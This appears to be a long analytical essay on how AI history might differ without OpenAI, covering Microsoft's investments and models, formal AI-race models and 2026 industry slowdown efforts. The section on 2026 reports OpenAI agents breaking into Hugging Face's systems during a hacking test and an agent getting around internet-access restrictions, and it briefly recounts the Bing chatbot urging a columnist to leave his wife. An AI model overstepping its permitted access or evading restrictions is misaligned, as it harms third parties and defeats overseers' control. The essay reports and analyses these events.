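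OpenAI used up that computing quickly. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for a lot more, probably worth about $300 million at list prices, for OpenAI's work on the video game Dota. Windows Central reports that Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, replied that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue to make sense. Microsoft turned Altman down, and Google supplied the computing instead.

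The executives were still arguing about OpenAI in January 2018. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited its lab and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". They stayed involved mainly because they feared OpenAI would move to Amazon. In Zander's worst case, it would do so, criticise Microsoft in public and then produce some big innovation, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

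Microsoft changed its mind about OpenAI after OpenAI and Google had shown what they could do with language. Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott had come to find OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. In June 2019 Scott and Hood asked the board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott told the directors that without OpenAI, Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme "time-consuming and risky".

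Before Microsoft had paid OpenAI anything, Bill Gates, one of the most influential people at the company, argued that it should build AI in-house instead. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", and has also recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Fortune).

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It did not publicize the second investment until it announced the third. A Microsoft executive told a court that by June 2026 the company's total spending on OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's models, had passed $100 billion.

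Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that he was proud Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing to sponsor this fledgling lab" (The Indian Express). He was defending Microsoft against the charge that it had helped turn a charity into a business, and he overstated the point. Microsoft's billion dollars made up 85% of the money in OpenAI's new for-profit company, which implies that other investors had put in nearly $180 million. One of them was Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member. Altman later told colleagues that Hoffman had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would", according to messages published in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. But nobody else is known to have offered close to a billion dollars, so Nadella was probably right that OpenAI had few other ways to raise that much.

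### Microsoft's own language models

In February 2020, eight months after Scott's email, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG. With 17 billion parameters, it was the largest language model anyone had published, ahead of Google's T5 with 11 billion. Either Scott had exaggerated how far behind Microsoft was, or the problems were easier to fix than he feared.

Microsoft managed this largely with its own software, DeepSpeed, which addressed a shortage of GPU memory. Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With the usual method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for the latest correction, and 12 for a more precise copy and running averages that keep the corrections steady. A model with 17 billion parameters therefore needs about 272 gigabytes, but the GPUs Microsoft was using held 32 gigabytes each.

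Engineers can split a model across 16 GPUs, so that each holds 17 gigabytes. But the GPUs then have to exchange results at every layer, which slows them down. Training also uses many such groups of GPUs at once, each working on different text, and normally every group stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. DeepSpeed divides the 12 extra bytes among the groups. Each group updates its own share of the parameters and sends the new values to the others. With 64 groups, the memory that each group needs per parameter is

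4 + 12/64 ≈ 4.2 bytes

The model then fits on four GPUs, with about 18 gigabytes on each. Microsoft could train it on 64 groups of four GPUs, or 256 in total, instead of the 1,024 it would otherwise have needed. Microsoft also released DeepSpeed publicly, and in 2022 an international group of researchers used it to help train BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3.

Microsoft's next big model was Megatron-Turing NLG, which it built with Nvidia and announced in October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters and was trained on Nvidia's supercomputer. The table compares both models with OpenAI's on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model guesses the last word of a passage. The models were given no examples of the task.

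| Model | Announced | Parameters | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 63.2% |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | 68.0% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 76.2% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 76.6% |

Turing-NLG trained on about 157 billion tokens, which implies about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or roughly a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. Megatron-Turing NLG used almost three times as much compute as GPT-3 but scored only slightly higher on this test, partly because it was trained on far too little text for its size.

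Neither model became a widely used product. Microsoft let a small group of academics try Turing-NLG, and used related models to improve its search results and suggest text in its office software. Megatron-Turing NLG was mainly a demonstration of what the two companies' hardware and software could do. Its parameters alone took up more than a terabyte of memory, so loading it required at least 14 of the best GPUs of the time. Nobody had trained it to follow instructions, either.

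Microsoft also had OpenAI's models to sell. It got an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020, and in June 2021 it released its first product built on OpenAI's technology, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Microsoft teams that wanted a language model had little reason to choose one of Microsoft's own. The obscurity of those models is therefore weak evidence about a world without OpenAI, where Microsoft's best model would have been Turing-NLG or something like it.

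It is less certain that Microsoft would have built Turing-NLG. The model wrote text from left to right, as GPT-2 did, and Microsoft compared it with GPT-2 and a larger Nvidia model that copied GPT-2's design. Turing-NLG is therefore good evidence of what Microsoft would have done if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2. But if OpenAI had never been founded, Microsoft might well have used the same software and GPUs to train bigger versions of BERT, which were more obviously useful for a search engine.

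### Building alone

Without OpenAI, Microsoft's researchers would at least have had less competition for chips. Nadella testified that the company couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams (GeekWire). He called the investment a "one-way door". In 2022 he was already worried that OpenAI held all the important intellectual property and that Microsoft was spending heavily without controlling its own future, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*.

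But Microsoft would not necessarily have used the chips for a model like GPT-3. Gates had argued for an in-house programme and had long encouraged Microsoft's researchers to build a really good AI assistant, but he doubted that large language models were the right approach. Heath quotes a draft chapter of a book Nadella was co-writing, which describes this scepticism in its account of a dinner at Gates's house in August 2022, where Altman demonstrated GPT-4. If Microsoft had followed Gates's advice in 2019, it could have spent a billion dollars on AI and still missed large language models for several years.

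Microsoft's recent work gives some idea of how quickly it can build its own models. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run its consumer AI business. His group's first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, ranked only 13th on a popular leaderboard when it was released in August 2025. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing AGI independently.

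A year later Microsoft was much closer to the leaders. In October 2026 it announced that it had finished the main training of MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active at a time. The run took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Suleyman told staff that the model was stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*.

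Suleyman's claim is based on Microsoft's internal tests and compares the models before the later training that makes them useful. By then, OpenAI had also released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Microsoft launched a set of specialised models, including one for programming that it says delivers 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the cost. Microsoft chose the benchmarks, and it was still working on a general-purpose frontier model, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*.

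Even if we take these results at face value, Microsoft took about two and a half years after hiring Suleyman to get near the frontier, using methods that were already known. It also had help that wouldn't exist in a world without OpenAI. It holds a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and Suleyman's comparison used technical information about OpenAI's models. Musk's lawyers said in a filing that in 2021 Microsoft won the right to place up to ten employees inside OpenAI, and later up to twenty. A Microsoft that started in 2019 would have been less far behind, but it would have had to work out much more for itself.

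### Backing another laboratory

Microsoft was willing to buy AI expertise. In 2012 it bid for Hinton and Sutskever's company, but Google won the auction. In 2017 it bought Maluuba, a Montreal start-up working on language, and in 2018 it bought Semantic Machines, which worked on conversational AI. Neither purchase led to a model like GPT-3.

Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had no obvious place to invest a billion dollars in AI in 2019. Google owned DeepMind, and Cohere had only just been founded. Microsoft has since invested in Inflection, Mistral and Anthropic, but all three started after GPT-3. The most likely candidate would have been a company started by people leaving Google, such as Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who left in 2021. Microsoft would have had good reason to back them, since it would have gained a language model and taken two of Google's best researchers out of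 Google's reach.

Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have made its first big investment in a language-model lab two or three years later than it did, and the investment might have been smaller. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI grew as the models improved. It refused Altman's request when OpenAI was mainly working on Dota, then invested $1 billion after GPT-2 and $2 billion after GPT-3. It was negotiating the $10 billion investment in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI already had GPT-4 to demonstrate. Nadella and Scott were willing to take risks, but they wanted to see a promising model before they paid for a bigger one.

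### Staying a cloud supplier

Microsoft could also have kept renting out computers and left the models to others. This would have been easiest, because Microsoft was already doing it. Even after the company decided to invest in OpenAI, Hood expected most of the money to come from cloud revenue.

As a supplier, though, Microsoft would have bought large numbers of GPUs only if customers wanted them. Scott argued to the board, in part, that Microsoft's cloud needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show its engineers what to build. Google's engineers could learn this from the company's own researchers. Within six months of the 2019 deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built the supercomputer that trained GPT-3.

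Nobody else seems to have been asking Microsoft for anything similar. During the argument over Dota, Nadella compared OpenAI with Microsoft's own teams and its other customers, writing that it was "pushing AI at a level none of our first party or third parties are". Buying computing at that scale would also have been expensive for a rival laboratory. Fortune (2019) pointed out that research groups inside cloud companies didn't have to pay market rates for computing, which put an independent laboratory like OpenAI at a disadvantage.

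### How much later would the money have come?

Microsoft would probably have kept renting out computers, spent more on its own language research because of BERT, and looked for a start-up to buy. This would have improved its search and office software fairly soon, but Microsoft would not have built a large general language model until somebody there wanted one or somebody elsewhere showed that it worked.

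If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-2, the wait for a model like GPT-3 might have been only a year or two. Microsoft had its own language model, Turing-NLG, by early 2020, and it had the software to train a model ten times larger. It would have needed many more GPUs but could easily have afforded them.

If OpenAI had never been founded, a delay of two to four years seems more likely, so Microsoft would have had a model like GPT-3 sometime between 2022 and 2024. Google would probably have built one first. Microsoft and Nvidia needed 17 months to follow GPT-3 with a larger model, so Microsoft could have matched Google within a year or two of seeing a published result. It would have taken longer if Google had kept the result secret. These dates also assume that Scott, or someone like him, kept winning arguments against colleagues who preferred other approaches.

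Once Microsoft had a good model, it would have had less reason than Google not to release it. Microsoft earned far less from search advertising, so it had less to lose if chatbots replaced search. It also had reason to think people would use a chatbot, because XiaoIce, which it launched in China in 2014, had attracted hundreds of millions of users. Microsoft's main reason for caution would have been Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay might have made Microsoft delay a release by some months, but it didn't stop the company from adding a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, when it saw a chance to take customers from Google.

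## Would fewer competitors have meant more care?

Critics of OpenAI think the kind of rivalry that drew Microsoft into launching a chatbot makes AI companies careless, so a field with fewer competitors would have been safer. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this argument, and we can compare their models with what the companies did.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper came out two years before OpenAI was founded, so they can't have designed the model with OpenAI in mind.

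### Giving up safety for speed

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which hurts every team equally.

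Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if the winner causes a disaster

Enmity (e) measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The stronger team has a lead of Δ and chooses safety level s. The weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from overtaking is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

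s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, this gives:

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Rival's payoff if it overtakes | Rival's payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
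| No rival | 1 | 0% | | |

If the leader in the first row took every precaution anyway, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.6 to the rival, compared with only 0.2 if it let the leader win. The leader would have to cut its precautions slightly to get back in front, the rival would respond by cutting its own slightly more, and this would continue until the leader's safety level reached 0.5 and the rival's reached 0.1.

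Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a team with no rival, but their payoffs imply that it would take every precaution, since it would gain nothing from speed. A team with a lead of 0.8 would do the same. So in this model, a company with rivals can still be careful if it is far enough ahead.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, the teams are closely matched and a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions, but when µ is large, capability usually decides the race.

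Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of information. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en). If a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(e(n − 1) + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses Δ/e as before. In each case the maximum is 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8:

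| What the teams know | µ = 1: 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | µ = 5: 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 58% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 71% | 80% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 69% | 79% | 15% | 22% | 32% |

Lower enmity between the teams makes the race safer, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

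Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is 5, a third team slightly reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When the teams know nothing, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formula stays at zero until n is greater than µ/e, although they write that extra teams always add danger. With the numbers in the table, six teams could race without any risk.

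When every team's capability is public, how safe the race is depends only on the gap between the best two teams. A newcomer weaker than both therefore does no harm, and one that beats the old leader by a wide margin makes the race safer.

### OpenAI as the extra team

In the public version of the model, OpenAI's founding would have made no difference at first, because even its founders thought it was far behind Google and DeepMind. It could have affected how careful Google was only once it came close to the front, which in language models happened with GPT-3 in 2020. Even then, Google kept its chatbots private for more than two years, probably because it didn't think a race over chatbots was worth winning.

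The effect of removing OpenAI also depends on how capable the next competitor would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google's capability is 1, OpenAI's is 0.8 and Microsoft's is 0.4, with enmity still at 0.8. Google's lead over OpenAI is 0.2, so its safety level is 0.25. Without OpenAI, its lead is 0.6 and its safety level rises to 0.75. But if Microsoft's capability is 0.7, removing OpenAI raises Google's safety level only to about 0.38.

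Google Brain and DeepMind were partly separate teams until 2023 and arguably raced each other, but their shared owner would profit whichever of them succeeded. In the model, if the enmity between them was only 0.1, a lead of 0.1 was enough for full safety. Individual researchers, though, may have cared more than shareholders about which group got the credit.

Enmity between OpenAI's founders and DeepMind was much higher, judging by their emails. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI can be read as an attempt to eliminate enmity just before the end of the race.

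The model fits less well where it treats each team's capability as fixed from the start. Other laboratories learned what to build from GPT-3 and got money to build it because of ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore have brought AGI closer without making anyone less careful, and we couldn't tell from this model because it has no dates. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but human feedback made ChatGPT both less offensive and more useful.

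### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped back from daily work but came in to discuss the response. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, one day before Microsoft presented its chatbot for Bing.

Google had kept earlier chatbots private partly because they made things up, but its advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot wrongly claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done that in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

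Microsoft let people from a waiting list try the Bing chatbot straight away. Nadella said he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within ten days the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release under its own name until 14 March, after spending about six months making it safer. In this case OpenAI was more careful with its model than Microsoft was.

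These launches are good evidence that competition made both companies hurry, but weaker evidence that it makes disasters more likely. In the model, there is one finish line and nobody recovers from a mistake, whereas Microsoft changed its chatbot within days and Google waited another six weeks before letting the public use Bard. Investors also punished Google for its carelessness, so competition gave it a reason to check its advertisements more carefully.

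Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, because that leaves fewer teams in the race. But when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, it was trying to catch up with OpenAI by pooling the two laboratories' researchers and chips. A stronger runner-up reduces the leader's advantage, which makes the leader less careful according to the formula Δ/e.

Google was cautious while it believed it was ahead and hurried once it thought it was behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which volunteers could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely each round. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their unsafe moves, which also depended on what their opponent did and on the fear of falling behind. We can't infer from a game how a company with billions of dollars at stake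 will act, but Google and the volunteers seem to have reacted in much the same way.

### What changes if laboratories can respond

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the last stretch before AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. If it spends less, the final stretch takes longer and safety researchers have more time to learn. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins them all, and a laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard (for small amounts, roughly the probability of catastrophe) by at least

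Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is their monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates but gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. The second term is the reward for beating the others, so it disappears when there is only one laboratory, and the requirement falls to r.

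| Laboratories | Required reduction in hazard per month | Compute spent on research | Length of final stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan calculated the figures in the first row for three laboratories under a common rule, but a single laboratory faces the same condition.

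We shouldn't treat these numbers as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The first row is also hard to believe, because the laboratories in the model earn nothing from better products along the way. Without rivals, Google would still have wanted to improve its search engine and advertising, so it would hardly have cut research to 0.06% of its compute.

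The pattern in the table is more useful than the exact values. Going from one laboratory to two does far more damage than going from three to four. If Google would otherwise have been alone, OpenAI's entry did a lot of damage. If Microsoft, Facebook and a start-up from Google would all have been racing by now anyway, removing OpenAI would help little. But a history without OpenAI might also have no Anthropic or xAI, so it could have three fewer competitors.

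In a version of the model where every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings, none can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. This is close to the open research that Musk says he wanted from OpenAI. In practice, laboratories have published much less fully, and publishing also helps newcomers enter the race, as Google's transformer paper helped OpenAI.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is a risk only when the better of the two firms' AIs gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and advancing at the pace of safety research are both stable. If it is high enough, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into the pace of safety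 research.

This middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β is how fast they shrink with its rival's. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls inside it. Against a rival that always races, the leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it doesn't, so it keeps racing. If it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, it slows down. The same two firms facing the same danger may therefore race or not, depending on what they expect of each other, and we can't tell which by counting competitors.

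Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its precautions. Real laboratories see one another's products and change their plans every few months, so the newer assumption that firms can react to each other over time is more realistic.

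These models also differ on how much one laboratory can achieve by slowing down alone. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn implies that if one laboratory convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main example, two rivals also slow down, but they cut research only from 50% of their compute to 35%. Risk then falls by 27% as much as it would under a rule for all three.

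### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Several leading laboratories tried to slow down in 2026, which is a better test of whether competitors can restrain themselves than anything in 2023.

OpenAI stopped some of its work after accidents. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had released Astra 6.2, which thezvi mentions in *AI #196* alongside a new Gemini model from Google.

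Other people in the industry asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to help develop ways to slow the whole field. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That month several of them signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on safety checks, but it set no limit on speed.

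On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, points out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

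Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no accident had prompted the delay. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company also disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement would be a legal risk.

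A company can sincerely ask to be regulated while it keeps racing, because it may want a rule for everyone but be unwilling to stop alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

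The pauses show that a laboratory with close rivals can stop for a few weeks. They also support OpenAI's critics, because a Google with a five-year lead would have lost very little by pausing for six weeks. No company managed to pause for a year, and the companies themselves blamed competition.

Part of this competition now comes from China. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Without OpenAI, they might be further behind, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started after ChatGPT. But China already had Baidu and other large technology companies, and it would probably have joined the race once the value of language models was clear.

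### The case against a single leader

In the 2013 model, the team with no rival is perfectly safe because it knows exactly which precautions are needed and wants to take them. A real company could be wrong about the danger. Suppose a single leader takes every precaution it can think of, but these prevent only half the possible disasters. The chance of disaster is then 50%, the same as for a leader in the model with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8.

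Google had worried mostly about embarrassing answers, and we don't know whether it would have been equally careful about an AI that behaved well in public but was hard to control. It might also have had less reason to find out. When a company has rivals, its researchers can work elsewhere if their managers ignore them, as Amodei and his colleagues showed when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. If only one company could afford to train the best models, a researcher who resigned in protest would have to give up working on them.

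Outsiders also learn more when companies compete for customers. Developers could pay to use GPT-3 and discover its faults, while DeepMind kept Gopher's existence private for a year. But competition also gives companies a reason to hide their methods and their accidents. OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3, and cited competition as one of the reasons.

The strongest reason to fear a monopoly is the power it would give its owner, which was also the founders' reason for starting OpenAI. In the 2013 model, a safe AI is a success whoever controls it, but the public may care who does. Suppose people value a safe AI at 1 if its power is widely shared, at v if one company controls it, and a disaster at 0. A single leader that is certain to be safe is worth v to them. A race with a 50% chance of disaster, and shared power otherwise, is worth 0.5 on average. They should prefer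 the single leader only if v is greater than 0.5.

However, a race can also end with one winner, and then the public gets only 0.5 × v, which is worse than having had a single careful leader all along. Competition protects people from concentrated power only if several companies reach AGI at about the same time and stay independent afterwards. At the end of 2026 several companies are close together at the front, so OpenAI's founders have the rivalry they wanted for now. That rivalry may not last if AI systems start to do most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow quickly.

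Attempts to slow the race might concentrate power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford audits that start-ups can't. He has a point about costs, but a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect most start-ups. A government dealing with Google alone would have had only one company to inspect, but no competing laboratory to check Google's claims with.

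## If language models had come later, would AGI come later too?

OpenAI's critics like the idea of a field with fewer rivals mainly because it might leave more time before AGI. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have trained a model like GPT-3 a few years later than OpenAI did. Whether AGI would also come later depends on what limits the pace of AI progress.

### Waiting for chips or for ideas

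In a comment on Critch's 2023 defence of OpenAI, one reader described two simplified worlds. In the first, progress is limited only by compute, so AGI arrives once computing is cheap enough. In the second, progress is limited by insight, and AGI comes after a series of steps that people have to take roughly in order. Some steps are ideas, such as the transformer. Others are expensive experiments, such as scaling GPT-2 up to GPT-3, which have to wait until somebody will pay for them.

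Suppose that language models come four years later without OpenAI. With invented dates, the two worlds look like this:

| History | Large language model | Popular chatbot | AGI | From language model to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With OpenAI | 2020 | 2022 | 2035 | 15 years |
| Without OpenAI, compute-limited | 2024 | 2026 | 2035 | 11 years |
| Without OpenAI, insight-limited | 2024 | 2026 | 2039 | 15 years |

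In the compute-limited world, AGI can't be built until the chips of 2035 exist, so OpenAI only made the intermediate steps happen earlier. The reader thought this would be strictly good, because researchers would get models to study and the public would get an earlier warning. In the insight-limited world, OpenAI took one step early, and every later step, including AGI, came earlier by the same amount. The public still got an earlier warning, but no more time between the warning and AGI.

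The reader called both models false, since a laboratory can partly make up for a weak method with more computing, or for less computing with a better method. But they thought the real world was closer to the insight-limited model, and guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later. Sutton's essay on the falling cost of computing points more towards the compute-limited model.

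The main limit on AI progress can also change over time. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Willison quotes Karpathy recalling that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field needed better ideas, but that after the GPT-3 paper he knew exactly what to do with one. If he is right, a lack of ideas held the field back until somebody tried GPT-3, and delaying GPT-3 would have held it back for longer.

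### Hardware overhang

A common argument at OpenAI in its early years was that starting sooner was safer because of hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists but is not yet used for AI. The longer it takes to discover a method that can use this power, the more of it there is. A laboratory that started late could therefore follow its first large model with much larger ones very quickly, leaving everyone else little time to adjust. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* recounts that Altman made this argument publicly in February 2023, when he wrote that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

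AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the idea with a five-year ban on improving AI. Chips would keep getting better during the ban, so when it ended, laboratories could immediately train much larger models. AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found no good examples, although the discussion of the post mentions land speed records as a partial one. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because a technology rarely goes years without progress while its most important input keeps improving.

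Cheaper chips alone would not have produced a very large overhang by 2024. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a lab that starts four years late gets about three times as much computing for the same money. Training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computing as training GPT-3, mostly because OpenAI was willing to spend far more on it.

But a late starter could also have raised its spending quickly. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By 2024 Google would surely have owned the equivalent for its other work, even if it had never built a chatbot. OpenAI took a little over two years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Once Google's managers were convinced, they could have made a similar jump in perhaps a year, which would have made up some of the delay.

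Shortly before GPT-4's release, one researcher who had left OpenAI thought the overhang effect was probably real. He thought it had done more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed at the time. But he thought OpenAI's acceleration was harmful overall, partly because it gave the safety research community less time to grow. He suspected people at OpenAI had believed the overhang argument partly because it suited them.

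### Would the chips have been there anyway?

The overhang argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate even without demand from AI. If companies built most of them because of ChatGPT, a developer who started later would have had far fewer.

Nvidia's sales are a fairly good test of how much chatbots raised demand for chips, because it sells similar chips to data centres and to people who play video games. It reported about $15 billion of data-centre revenue in the year to January 2023, and about $115 billion two years later. Revenue from gaming, which doesn't depend on chatbots, rose from about $9 billion to $11 billion over the same period. Data-centre revenue grew by about 41% in the year to January 2023, before ChatGPT could have affected it much. At that rate, it would have reached $30 billion in the year to January 2025, about a quarter of the real figure. Part of the increase came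 from higher prices, so the number of chips sold rose by less than revenue. Nvidia's figures also leave out the chips Google makes for itself.

The computers that train frontier models have grown even faster. The table uses the estimates in *Slowdown After 2028*. Those for 2026 were forecasts for one site in Texas.

| Year | Chips | Speed of each chip (operations per second) | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
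| 2022 | 24,000 | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

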